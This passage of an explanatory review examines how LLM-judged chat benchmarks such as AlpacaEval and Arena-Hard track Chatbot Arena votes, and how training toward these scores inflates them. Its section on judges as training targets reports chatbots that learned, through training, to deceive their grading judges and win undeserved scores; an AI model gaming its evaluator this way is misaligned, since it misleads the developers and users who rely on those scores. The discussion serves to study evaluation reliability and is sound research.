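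Yorke recommends choosing a few reasonable alternative setups in advance, running each at least twice, and publishing the changes in both the score and the individual outcomes. Without the repeat runs, a developer can't tell how many verdicts changed because of the new setup and how many would have changed anyway. In her experiment, disagreement between identical runs ranged from 2.0% to 21.2%, depending on the instructions.

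## How closely the scores track human votes

A judge can give the same verdicts on every run and still disagree with people about which answers are better. Benchmark designers therefore compare their rankings with Chatbot Arena's, and a high correlation is their main argument for trusting a win rate. The best-known correlations date from 2024 and cover models that developers have since replaced, and most later measurements are lower.

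### The correlations at release

When Dubois and colleagues introduced length control in 2024, they compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's. The Spearman correlation was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the length-controlled one. This improvement could have been chance, since a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Li and colleagues tested Arena-Hard on a smaller set, the 20 highest-ranked Arena models that were also on AlpacaEval's leaderboard in April 2024. They used Arena's ranking for English prompts.

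| Measure | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.800 | 0.779 | 0.642 |
| Pairs in opposite order, out of 190 | 19 | 21 | 34 |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

On these models, length-controlled AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.919 with the human ranking instead of 0.98. The method was the same, so the correlation depended on which models the researchers included and which version of the ranking they used.

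### Three measures that take uncertainty into account

Rank correlations don't reflect the size of the gaps between models, so Li and colleagues added three measures that use bootstrapping to estimate how certain each benchmark's ranking is.

MT-Bench separated only 43 of the 190 model pairs (gave them non-overlapping confidence intervals), compared with 166 for Arena-Hard. MT-Bench's Spearman correlation was still close to 0.9, so it put most models in roughly the right order, but with only 80 questions it could rarely establish that one model was ahead of another. Calculating separability doesn't require human votes, so a high value isn't evidence that the order is right. For example, a judge that always picked the longer answer would separate many models clearly.

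Agreement with confidence measures how closely a benchmark's ranking matches the human ranking. Each pair of models scores 1 if both rankings confidently separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if both confidently separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking does not confidently separate them. The agreement is the average score over all pairs. For example, if two rankings of five models confidently agree on seven of the ten pairs, confidently disagree on one, and the other two pairs score 0, the agreement is (7 − 1) / 10, or 60%.

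The published figures don't quite fit this definition. The average can't exceed either ranking's separability (the share of pairs it separates), but Arena-Hard's average of 90.9% is higher than both its own separability and Chatbot Arena's, which was 85.8%. The researchers probably left some pairs out of the average, such as those the human votes could not separate.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. For each pair of models, the bootstrap gives a probability that the first ranks below the second, and the human ranking gives the outcome, 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't:

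Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is an average over pairs of models, and lower is better. If a benchmark gives the correct order of a pair a probability of 0.9, that pair counts as 0.01 in the average, while a probability of 0.6 counts as 0.16. If the order is wrong, the same probabilities count as 0.81 and 0.36. A benchmark that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25. MT-Bench had a better Brier score than AlpacaEval although it put more pairs in the wrong order, presumably because it gave its wrong orders lower probabilities.

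The Brier score captures the size of the difference between two models only indirectly, though Li and colleagues present it as a way to do so. With enough prompts, the bootstrap will give a probability near 1 even to a tiny difference, so the score reflects the number of prompts as well as the size of the gaps.

### Where the 98.6% comes from

The summary of the Arena-Hard paper gives a correlation of 98.6% with human rankings, and its conclusion gives an agreement of 98.6%. Neither figure comes from the main comparison above. Li and colleagues ran the comparison in four ways, always with the same 20 models:

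| Human ranking | Arena-Hard score | Agreement with confidence | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All English prompts | Unadjusted | 90.9% | 0.932 | 0.800 |
| Hard English prompts | Unadjusted | 98.6% | 0.967 | 0.874 |
| Hard English prompts, style-controlled | Unadjusted | 94.4% | 0.949 | 0.853 |
| Hard English prompts, style-controlled | Style-controlled | 98.6% | 0.986 | 0.937 |

The 98.6% correlation appears only in the last row, where the researchers restricted the human votes to hard prompts and applied style control to both rankings. The same number also appears twice as an agreement with confidence, so the two measures are easy to confuse. The number of pairs in the opposite order falls from 19 in the first row to 6 in the last.

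Comparing a benchmark of hard prompts with votes on hard prompts is reasonable, but the 98.6% correlation doesn't apply to Arena-Hard's unadjusted scores or to what Arena's visitors prefer in general. Other researchers often repeat the number without mentioning these limits. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, for example, cites it simply as Arena-Hard's correlation with Chatbot Arena.

### Later measurements

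*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compares how several benchmarks rank 23 models, from the small Gemma 2 2B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, with Arena's style-controlled ranking of April 2025. It repeats the comparison with Arena's unadjusted ranking. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Benchmark | Style-controlled human ranking | Unadjusted human ranking |
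|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.761 | 0.839 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.815 |
| IFEval | 0.919 | 0.893 |

Arena-Hard's scores still tracked human votes fairly well, but AlpacaEval's correlation was far below the 0.98 reported at its release. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the models they tested were stronger and therefore harder to rank.

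The corrections for length and style raised the correlations in 2024 but lowered all four here. For instance, Llama 3.1 405B ranked 22nd in the human votes and Gemma 2 9B ranked 74th. AlpacaEval's raw win rates put them in the same order, at 33.6% and 29.1%, but length control reversed it, giving Llama 39.2% and Gemma 44.9%. Most of the drops in correlation are small enough to be due to chance, but they are still a reason not to assume that a correction that makes a score harder to manipulate also brings it closer to human votes.

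IFEval uses a program instead of an LLM judge to check whether models follow instructions, many of them about formatting. Its scores correlated slightly more strongly with the style-controlled human ranking than Arena-Hard's did. Better models tend to do better on most tests, so a benchmark can reproduce much of the human ranking without measuring what people like about the answers. Correlation with the human ranking is therefore weak evidence on its own that an LLM judge shares human preferences.

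In August 2026, Lushtaku and colleagues tested judges on battles from the Arena itself. They took 100 random English prompts for the 20 models with the most battles and had each judge compare the same answers that visitors had seen, so neither a baseline nor a benchmark's choice of prompts could affect the result. The judges that followed ordinary instructions produced rankings whose Spearman correlations with the human ranking were between 0.67 and 0.78. The instructions from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, at 0.73 and 0.75, did about as well as the researchers' own. Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained specially for judging, reached only 0.48.

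### Closely matched models lower the correlation

The strength of the models in a study can change the correlation even if the judge stays exactly the same. Suppose people rank eight models A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, and a benchmark ranks them B, A, D, C, E, F, G, H. The benchmark has swapped two pairs of neighbours at the top and got everything else right. The sum of the squared differences in rank is 4, so Spearman's correlation is

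1 − (6 × 4) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.95

Now suppose a new study leaves out the four weak models, E to H. The judge's verdicts on the others are unchanged and so are its two mistakes, but the correlation is

1 − (6 × 4) / (4 × 15) = 0.60

Kendall's correlation falls from 0.86 to 0.33. The weak models had raised the correlation because they were easy to place.

Liu and colleagues' published scores are an example of this. Seven of their 23 models ranked 92nd or lower in the human votes, well below the rest, and both Arena-Hard and length-controlled AlpacaEval ranked the same seven last. Without those seven, Arena-Hard's correlation with the human votes falls from 0.905 to about 0.74, and AlpacaEval's falls from 0.746 to about 0.3. AlpacaEval's ranking of the 16 stronger models matched the human ranking only weakly.

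Gao and colleagues designed a version of Kendall's correlation that counts only pairs of models whose Arena ratings differ by less than a chosen limit. It also leaves out pairs whose confidence intervals overlap in the human ranking, because the votes don't establish an order for them. As they lowered the limit, the agreement between automatic benchmarks and people fell sharply. The effect also appears with search systems. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) removed the 15 weakest of 75 search systems from a comparison, and Kendall's correlation between human and automatic assessments fell from 0.89 to 0.84.

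The right range of models depends on the purpose. A wide range suits someone choosing among models of very different sizes. A developer comparing several versions of one model needs to know how the benchmark does on close pairs, and a correlation over a wide range is weak evidence of that.

### Other reasons why the figures differ

A correlation calculated from 20 models is imprecise, no matter how many prompts are used. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation with 15 models when the true value is near zero. The error is smaller for high correlations, but Lushtaku and colleagues' intervals were still very wide. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the correlation was 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.91. That interval includes the 0.905 that Liu and colleagues found for Arena-Hard, so the two results don't prove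 that agreement with people has declined.

When a comparison covers very few models, benchmarks that are nearly the same can look different. *Auto-Arena* (2024), which describes a benchmark where models debate each other, reports correlations of 0.857 for Arena-Hard and 0.821 for length-controlled AlpacaEval on nine models. Without ties, Spearman's formula can produce both values for seven models but neither for nine, so these two benchmarks probably had scores for only seven of the models. With seven models, 0.821 and 0.857 are adjacent possible values.

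*STRABLE* (2026), a study of machine learning on tables, derives how quickly two independent benchmarks of the same kind converge as they grow. The expected Kendall correlation between their rankings approaches 1, and for large benchmarks the remaining disagreement depends only on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart. This result does not carry over to an LLM judge and human voters, because they are not two samples of the same thing. If their preferences differ, their rankings can differ however many prompts the benchmark has.

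The choice of prompts also affects how closely the scores match human votes. Li and colleagues applied Arena-Hard's selection procedure to WildChat, whose prompts did not come from the Arena's visitors, and picked 250 prompts. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.915 with the human ranking, compared with 0.455 for 250 random WildChat prompts.

The correlation with human votes depends on the judge. On Arena-Hard's prompts and the same 20 models, it was 0.705 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, 0.770 with Claude 3 Opus, 0.932 with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.952 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Combining the last two gave 0.965. All of these judges are now outdated, but the differences between them show that a correlation measured with one judge may not hold for another, so it needs to be measured again when a benchmark changes its judge.

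With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.480 with the human ranking on Arena-Hard v2.0. Part of the gap between this and the original 0.932 comes from their use of Kendall correlation, which is usually lower than Spearman correlation. If the models' scores roughly follow a bell curve, a Kendall correlation of 0.480 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.67, which is at the lower end of what Lushtaku and colleagues found. It still means that about one pair of models in four was in the opposite order from the human ranking. The choice of baseline also adds to the differences between studies.

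### Agreement on single verdicts

Lushtaku and colleagues also measured how often a judge and a visitor picked the same answer. Two raters who choose at random will often agree by luck, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts this expected agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If there are no ties and each of the two answers wins half the time, chance agreement is 50%. Two raters who agree on 60% of the pairs then have a kappa of (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.2.

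The judges with ordinary instructions had kappas between 0.11 and 0.17. If there were no ties, judges with those kappas would agree with the visitor on about 56 to 59% of pairs. Zheng and colleagues reported 85% agreement on MT-Bench, which would be a kappa of about 0.7, but their models differed more in quality and their voters were mostly graduate students.

To see how well people do on the same kind of task, Lushtaku and colleagues relabelled 200 prompts in French and English themselves. Their labels agreed with the original votes at a kappa of 0.2. They write that the LLM judges outperformed this, but the best judge in their results reached only 0.17. A kappa from 200 prompts is uncertain by more than 0.1 in either direction, so the difference is too small to matter, and the judges and researchers were about equally bad at predicting the original votes.

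A good judge can still have a low kappa. Suppose that on every prompt, 60% of visitors would prefer one answer and 40% the other. A perfect judge that always picked the more popular answer would agree with a single random visitor only 60% of the time, for a kappa of 0.2. Two random visitors would agree even less often, on 52% of prompts. Researchers would need several votes on the same pair of answers to tell whether a low kappa comes from the judge's mistakes or from disagreement among voters, but the Arena normally has only one vote per pair.

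People agree much more on some other tasks. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), three people labelled each of 1,994 items, and the average kappa between them was 0.80. Of 54 LLM judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human scores, but only 27 of those also matched people's level of agreement on individual items. A judge can therefore follow the general pattern of human scores but still differ from people in ways the correlation doesn't show.

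The same can happen with rankings of models. Gao and colleagues compared how well judges predicted single human preferences with how well they ranked whole models, and the judges that did best at the first were not always best at the second. Lushtaku and colleagues' results for three sizes of Qwen3.5 follow a similar pattern:

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Spearman correlation of the ranking |
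|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Kappa rises with the size of the judge, but the smallest judge has the highest ranking correlation. With only 20 models, the differences in the last column are well within chance. Kappa is the better measure for choosing between two judges because it counts every battle as an observation. But it treats errors that favour one company's models the same as random errors, and only the biased errors distort a leaderboard.

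A third test compared the size of the gaps between models. The researchers replaced the human votes in 2,000 battles with verdicts from Gemma 4 31B and calculated Elo ratings from them. When they gave the judge their own instructions and used probabilities instead of plain wins and losses, the ratings differed from the human ones by an average of 54 points. A 54-point lead corresponds to a 58% chance of winning, so the ratings are accurate enough to place a new model in the right part of the leaderboard but not to order models that are close together.

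Agreement also varies by language. In three of the languages tested, the researchers could not rule out that the judges agreed with voters only by chance, and their software excludes these languages by default. There is little evidence that win rates on a multilingual benchmark such as m-Arena-Hard track human votes in languages where nobody has checked the judges against voters.

### Chatbot Arena as a standard

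All of these comparisons treat the Arena's votes as the correct answer. Liu and colleagues consider the Arena's data collection opaque and possibly biased, but they use its votes for lack of a better alternative.

If voters and LLM judges share a taste for length and formatting, the correlation rises, but this doesn't show that either recognises a good answer. The results for Arena-Hard are consistent with a small effect of this kind. Its unadjusted scores correlated more strongly with the unadjusted human ranking (0.936) than with the style-controlled one (0.905), while its style-controlled scores correlated more strongly with the style-controlled ranking (0.882) than with the unadjusted one (0.857). AlpacaEval doesn't follow this pattern, since even its length-controlled scores were closer to the unadjusted ranking.

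Surge AI, which sells data labelling by people, criticises the votes more harshly. Its staff checked 500 of them and disagreed with 52%, and it accuses voters of rewarding impressive-looking answers over correct ones. The company has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid votes are unreliable. Lushtaku and colleagues' relabelling also suggests that people often disagree on these prompts, even when they have no such interest.

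*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in April 2025, raised a different objection, that the Arena had treated developers unequally. Its researchers examined two million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

The researchers' main complaint was that some developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under false names, look at the scores, and publish only the best. They counted 27 such versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories.

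Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result, because every score contains some luck. If ten versions are equally good, the highest of their ten scores averages about 1.5 standard deviations above their true strength, or about 15 rating points if the standard deviation is 10. To test this on the real site, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

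LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer allowed to choose between the copies can publish the higher of two scores that differ only by chance.

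The operators' argument about the size of the effect is stronger. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated the gain by simulation, and LMArena objected that the result depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed between versions. The paper gives two inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and a gain of about 50 points from 20. The first would require a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive after the release. Eleven points raise the chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. That could move a model above one with a similar score, but it would hardly affect a correlation over a wide range of models. If the versions really differ in quality, the developer also gains by finding the best one, which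 LMArena considers a legitimate use of the site.

The second complaint was about how the data was divided. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the small company Reka. LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that open models received 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Much of this dispute is about which models count as open. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding those with downloadable weights brings its total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

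More battles make a model's score more precise but don't raise it. They help the developer by supplying prompts and votes, which it can use to train its next model to suit the Arena's visitors. Arena-Hard's prompts come from the same visitors, so this training could raise the model's position on both leaderboards. The two rankings would then still agree, even if the model had not improved for anyone else.

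The paper also found that the site had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley–Terry model connects models through their shared opponents. If some models leave early and the prompts or opponents then change, the scores of those models are no longer fully comparable with those of newer ones. A benchmark that scores all of them on the same prompts could disagree with the Arena's ranking for this reason alone.

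LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said it would label a model's published score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes if its developer had tested more than ten versions at once. Researchers who use the ranking to validate a benchmark can similarly leave out models whose scores are still based mostly on pre-release votes.

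## What happened when developers aimed at these scores

Researchers usually check a benchmark by comparing its scores with human votes on existing models. The two may stop agreeing once developers use the score to decide how to train the next model, because training can raise a score without making the answers better for people. Leaderboards and papers show how scores changed but rarely what a developer intended, and developers usually changed several things at once. A few controlled training experiments give better evidence of what caused the changes in scores.

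### The AlpacaEval leaderboard after length control

AlpacaEval introduced the length-controlled win rate in March 2024. The answers and the judge's verdicts stayed the same, so the length correction alone caused every change in rank. Dubois and colleagues published the changes for the top 15 and bottom 5 models, and the table shows eight of those models. The baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters.

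| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | +10 |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2 | 28.2 | +9 |
| Mistral Medium | 1,500 | 21.9 | 28.6 | 0 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |
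| pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | −8 |
| guanaco-13b | 1,774 | 3.5 | 3.0 | −12 |

The first four are proprietary models with short answers, and the rest are open models. Changes in rank alone can be misleading. Mistral Medium gained almost seven points but did not move up, because the models ranked near it also gained. A change of half a point dropped guanaco-13b 12 places because scores near the bottom were close together.

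Dubois and colleagues noted that the biggest losses were among open models that had undergone preference tuning, in which developers train a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. They thought developers of open models were likely to target AlpacaEval, and called the changes "consistent with the hypothesis" that those models had exploited its bias toward longer answers.

The same pattern could have arisen even if no developer had aimed at AlpacaEval. Three of the models have names that include PairRM, a small model that compares answers. Developers used it to produce preferences for training. If PairRM also favoured long answers, training on its choices would lengthen a model's answers whatever benchmark the developer had in mind. This is plausible, since several research groups were already trying to remove length bias from reward models, which grade answers during training.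 The leaderboard shows that long answers helped these models with this judge, but finding out why their answers were long would require the developers' training records, or copies of the same models trained without regard to the benchmark.

### SimPO: a large gain in score and a smaller one in votes

Researchers who invent methods of preference tuning need a quick way to compare them, and AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard became standard for this in 2024. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, used both to compare their method with eight others. SimPO gives each answer a reward based on how probable the model considers it:

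reward = β × log-probability of the answer / number of tokens

Training then adjusts the model to raise

P(preferred answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(reward of preferred answer − reward of rejected answer − γ)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a margin γ by which the preferred answer should lead. The constant β sets the scale. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps the model from drifting towards long answers. In one test with Mistral 7B, removing the division lengthened the average AlpacaEval answer from 1,868 to 2,345 characters and lowered the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%.

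Their best model started from Google's Gemma 2 9B. It generated up to five answers to each training prompt, and a reward model called ArmoRM ranked them. This step did not use AlpacaEval's judge.

| Measure | Gemma 2 9B | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 38.1 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 51.1 | 72.4 |
| Average AlpacaEval answer (characters) | 1,571 | 1,833 |
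| Arena-Hard | 40.8 | 59.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 72.7 | 72.2 |
| Rank in Chatbot Arena, September 2024 | 36th | 25th |

The answers got about 17% longer, but the length-controlled win rate rose by 21 points, so length explains only part of the gain. Scores on the two tests with known answers hardly changed. Human voters also preferred the new model, and it became the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters in the Arena. Meng and colleagues had relied only on automatic scores during development, so the votes were an independent check.

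Human votes in the Arena did not confirm the size of the improvement, however. This small model scored 17 points higher than the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, but 24 models still ranked above it in the Arena. Training on ArmoRM's preferences had apparently brought its answers closer to what AlpacaEval's judge preferred than to what human voters preferred.

### The same method with a higher cost

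After researchers released a version of Llama 3 8B tuned with SimPO, users reported that it did worse on mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers then repeated the training with different learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the model.

| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| Learning rate 0.0000004 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
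| Learning rate 0.0000005 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Learning rate 0.000001 (released version) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The first 18.6 points gained on AlpacaEval came with almost no loss on the other tests, but the last nine came with a loss of almost 20 points in mathematics. A developer who looked only at the win rate would choose the last row. Length control could not have revealed the problem, because the released version's answers were about 7% shorter than the original model's.

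Part of the decline depended on the prompt. The prompts for the tests in the table included no worked examples. With five examples, the MMLU score fell only from 67.1 to 66.5, so the model may have kept most of its knowledge but become worse at answering in the expected way. The mathematics score still fell by 13 points. In the same series of tests, the score on TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, rose by 12 points.

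Adding a second training goal, imitating the preferred answers directly, recovered about eight points on GSM8K. It also lowered the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%, so a developer looking only at the win rate would have rejected the change.

The choice of benchmark can also change which method looks best. With another version of Mistral 7B, a rival method called CPO scored 22.6% on Arena-Hard and SimPO scored 21.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. On AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, SimPO led 32.1% to 23.8%. CPO's answers were about 50% longer on both benchmarks, and Arena-Hard did not correct for length at the time.

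### A judge as the training target

Developers can aim at an LLM judge more directly by using its grades as the reward during training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and had it grade answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges, based on Alibaba's Qwen3, to reproduce those grades. Some of these judges reasoned before grading, and others gave a grade immediately. The researchers then trained chatbots to earn high grades from the smaller judges and had gpt-oss-120b grade the chatbots' answers.

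Chatbots trained with the judges that did not reason kept getting higher grades from those judges, but their grades from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. This is the usual sign that a model has learned to exploit its judge. Training with the reasoning judges seemed to go much better, because gpt-oss-120b also gave those chatbots high grades.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that the chatbots had learned to deceive the judges instead of doing what the prompts asked, even though the judges' instructions included safeguards against answers written to win undeserved grades. One of these chatbots, based on the small Llama 3.1 8B, had a win rate of about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, ahead of much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The judge was GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training.

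The null model had already shown that a person could design a reply to fool the judge, but in this experiment the trick emerged during training without anyone designing it. A developer could therefore submit a model with a badly inflated score without meaning to cheat. The trick worked on three different judges, so agreement between judges is weak evidence of quality once a model has trained against one of them. But gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, and the trick might have worked less well on a judge from another company.

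### When the target is human votes

Developers can also train on people's votes directly. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents do this in October 2026. In the first stage, each agent had six days to turn the same NVIDIA base model into a chatbot. The instructions named no benchmark, to make the agents less likely to train for one. The researchers then scored the ten chatbots on 20 benchmarks and collected blind votes from people at a conference and online.

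The LLM-judged chat benchmarks ranked the models much as human votes did, with correlations of 0.95 for WildBench and 0.85 for Arena-Hard v2.0. The correlation for AIME 2026, a competition mathematics test, was 0.10. With only ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Arena-Hard thus tracked votes well among current models whose developers had not been told to aim at it. However, the ten chatbots differed widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

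In the second stage, each agent received 213 to 276 of its own chatbot's battles, with the votes, and three more days of training. Huang and colleagues measured progress as the gap in style-controlled rating to NVIDIA's own chatbot, which took part in both rounds of voting. Eight of the ten agents narrowed the gap. The agent that used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved most. Its chatbot went from 207 points behind to 35 behind, which raises its expected chance of beating NVIDIA's from 23% to 45% when the answers have the same style. The chatbot's median answer also grew from 61 to 508 tokens.

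The median agent's benchmark score rose by only two points on a scale where 0 is the base model and 100 is NVIDIA's chatbot. The correlation between an agent's change on the benchmarks and its change in the votes was −0.19, but with ten models this is too uncertain to establish that the two are unrelated. The benchmark score also combines 12 tests, so it doesn't show how well Arena-Hard alone would have reflected the improvement.

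One agent's chatbot gained 68 points in the votes but lost 18 on the benchmark scale, mostly because its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring programs expected. It also gave much more help with harmful requests, which raised its score on a safety test from 2.6 to 24.5. Training on votes can thus damage qualities the voters weren't judging, much as training for a high AlpacaEval score made Llama worse at mathematics.

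These results are also relevant to the 2024 AlpacaEval leaderboard. In the first round of voting, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, so a developer who trained only on human preferences could also end up with a chatbot that writes longer answers. But five of the ten chatbots did not write longer answers after the second stage. The median answer from the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra fell from 519 to 305 tokens, and that chatbot stayed level with NVIDIA's in the style-controlled rating.

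### Training on data from Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much a developer gains on Arena-Hard from access to Chatbot Arena data. The researchers trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere base model, using the same settings and number of examples (about 166,000) for each. Only the share of examples from Arena battles differed. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics and code. GPT-4o judged each version's answers to Arena-Hard's 500 original prompts against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

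| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The paper reports that the win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, or 26 percentage points. The first 30% of Arena data accounted for 19 of those points. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, neither improved with the win rate nor fell steadily. The researchers trained only one model for each mixture, so the small differences in MMLU could be due to chance variation between training runs.

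The paper concludes that the benefit of Arena data is highly specific and may be overfitting, meaning the model learned peculiarities of the test instead of general skill. The experiment is better evidence that the benefit is specific than that it comes from overfitting. A model can give better chat answers without scoring higher on MMLU, and the Arena data may have been better training material for chat than the data it replaced. Testing the three models on chat prompts from a different source would help separate the two explanations.

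LMArena objected that the result isn't evidence about Chatbot Arena, because Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge, with no human votes. The objection is fair for the human ranking, but it doesn't weaken the result for Arena-Hard, where the gain was large even though the researchers had made little effort to maximise it.

Arena visitors also send many duplicate prompts. In 197,217 conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, removing duplicates and near-duplicates within each month eliminated an average of 20% of the prompts. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Arena-Hard's prompts come from the same site, so a developer who trains on Arena conversations may unknowingly include some test prompts or close copies of them.

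### How the benchmarks age

A benchmark's baseline becomes outdated as models improve, even if no developer aims at the benchmark. In 2024, the SimPO version of Gemma 2 9B already beat AlpacaEval's baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, on about two-thirds of the prompts. In JudgeArena's 2026 test, Qwen3.5-9B had a win rate of about 80% against the baselines of both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard v0.1. Both are small models. The strongest models of late 2026 probably beat these baselines on nearly every prompt, which leaves few prompts to distinguish them from one another.

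The old benchmarks can still rank weaker models, although their baselines are useless for comparing the leading models. Lushtaku and colleagues scored versions of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval and both versions of Arena-Hard, the win rate rose with model size, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

Providers can also retire the models used as judges, or update them without changing their names. The retirement of GPT-4o affects both releases of m-Arena-Hard, which use different versions of it as the judge, from August and May 2024. A judge with downloadable weights avoids both problems because anyone can keep a copy. But switching to one changes the scores, so developers have to judge the older models' answers again.

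Test prompts can also leak into training data. A model can then memorise the correct answers to a multiple-choice test. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have no answer key, but a developer could still train a model on their public prompts with answers the judge is known to like. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that any fixed set of prompts is open to this, though they didn't measure how often it happens.

Public training data contains items from other benchmarks. In *RSI Arena*, two agents searched their data for test questions without being told to. GPT-6 Astra found items from four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and a coding test, and restarted training from the base model twice. MiMo-V2.6-Pro removed more than 200,000 rows. These cases show how easily a developer can train on test questions by accident, but they don't show that the data included Arena-Hard or AlpacaEval prompts.

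### Who still uses these scores

Researchers were still using Arena-Hard in 2026. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of preference tuning, reports win rates against a fixed baseline, counting ties as half. Liu and colleagues ran their experiment at Meta. *RSI Arena* included Arena-Hard v2.0 among its 20 tests. Developers of multilingual models have used m-Arena-Hard, including in *Tower+* and *CroCo*. These papers don't show whether the largest developers still publish such scores when they release their flagship models.

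The setups still vary from one study to the next:

| Work | Prompts | Baseline | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, 2024 | Arena-Hard v0.1 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo |
| *The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025 | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
| Lushtaku and colleagues, 2026 | Arena-Hard v2.0 | o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
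| Yorke, 2026 | Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | o3-mini | GPT-4.1 |

Some of the changes have good reasons. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, is close in strength to the models that *The Leaderboard Illusion* trained. The set of prompts can also differ under the same benchmark name. *RSI Arena* left out the non-English prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0 and used only 504 of the 750.
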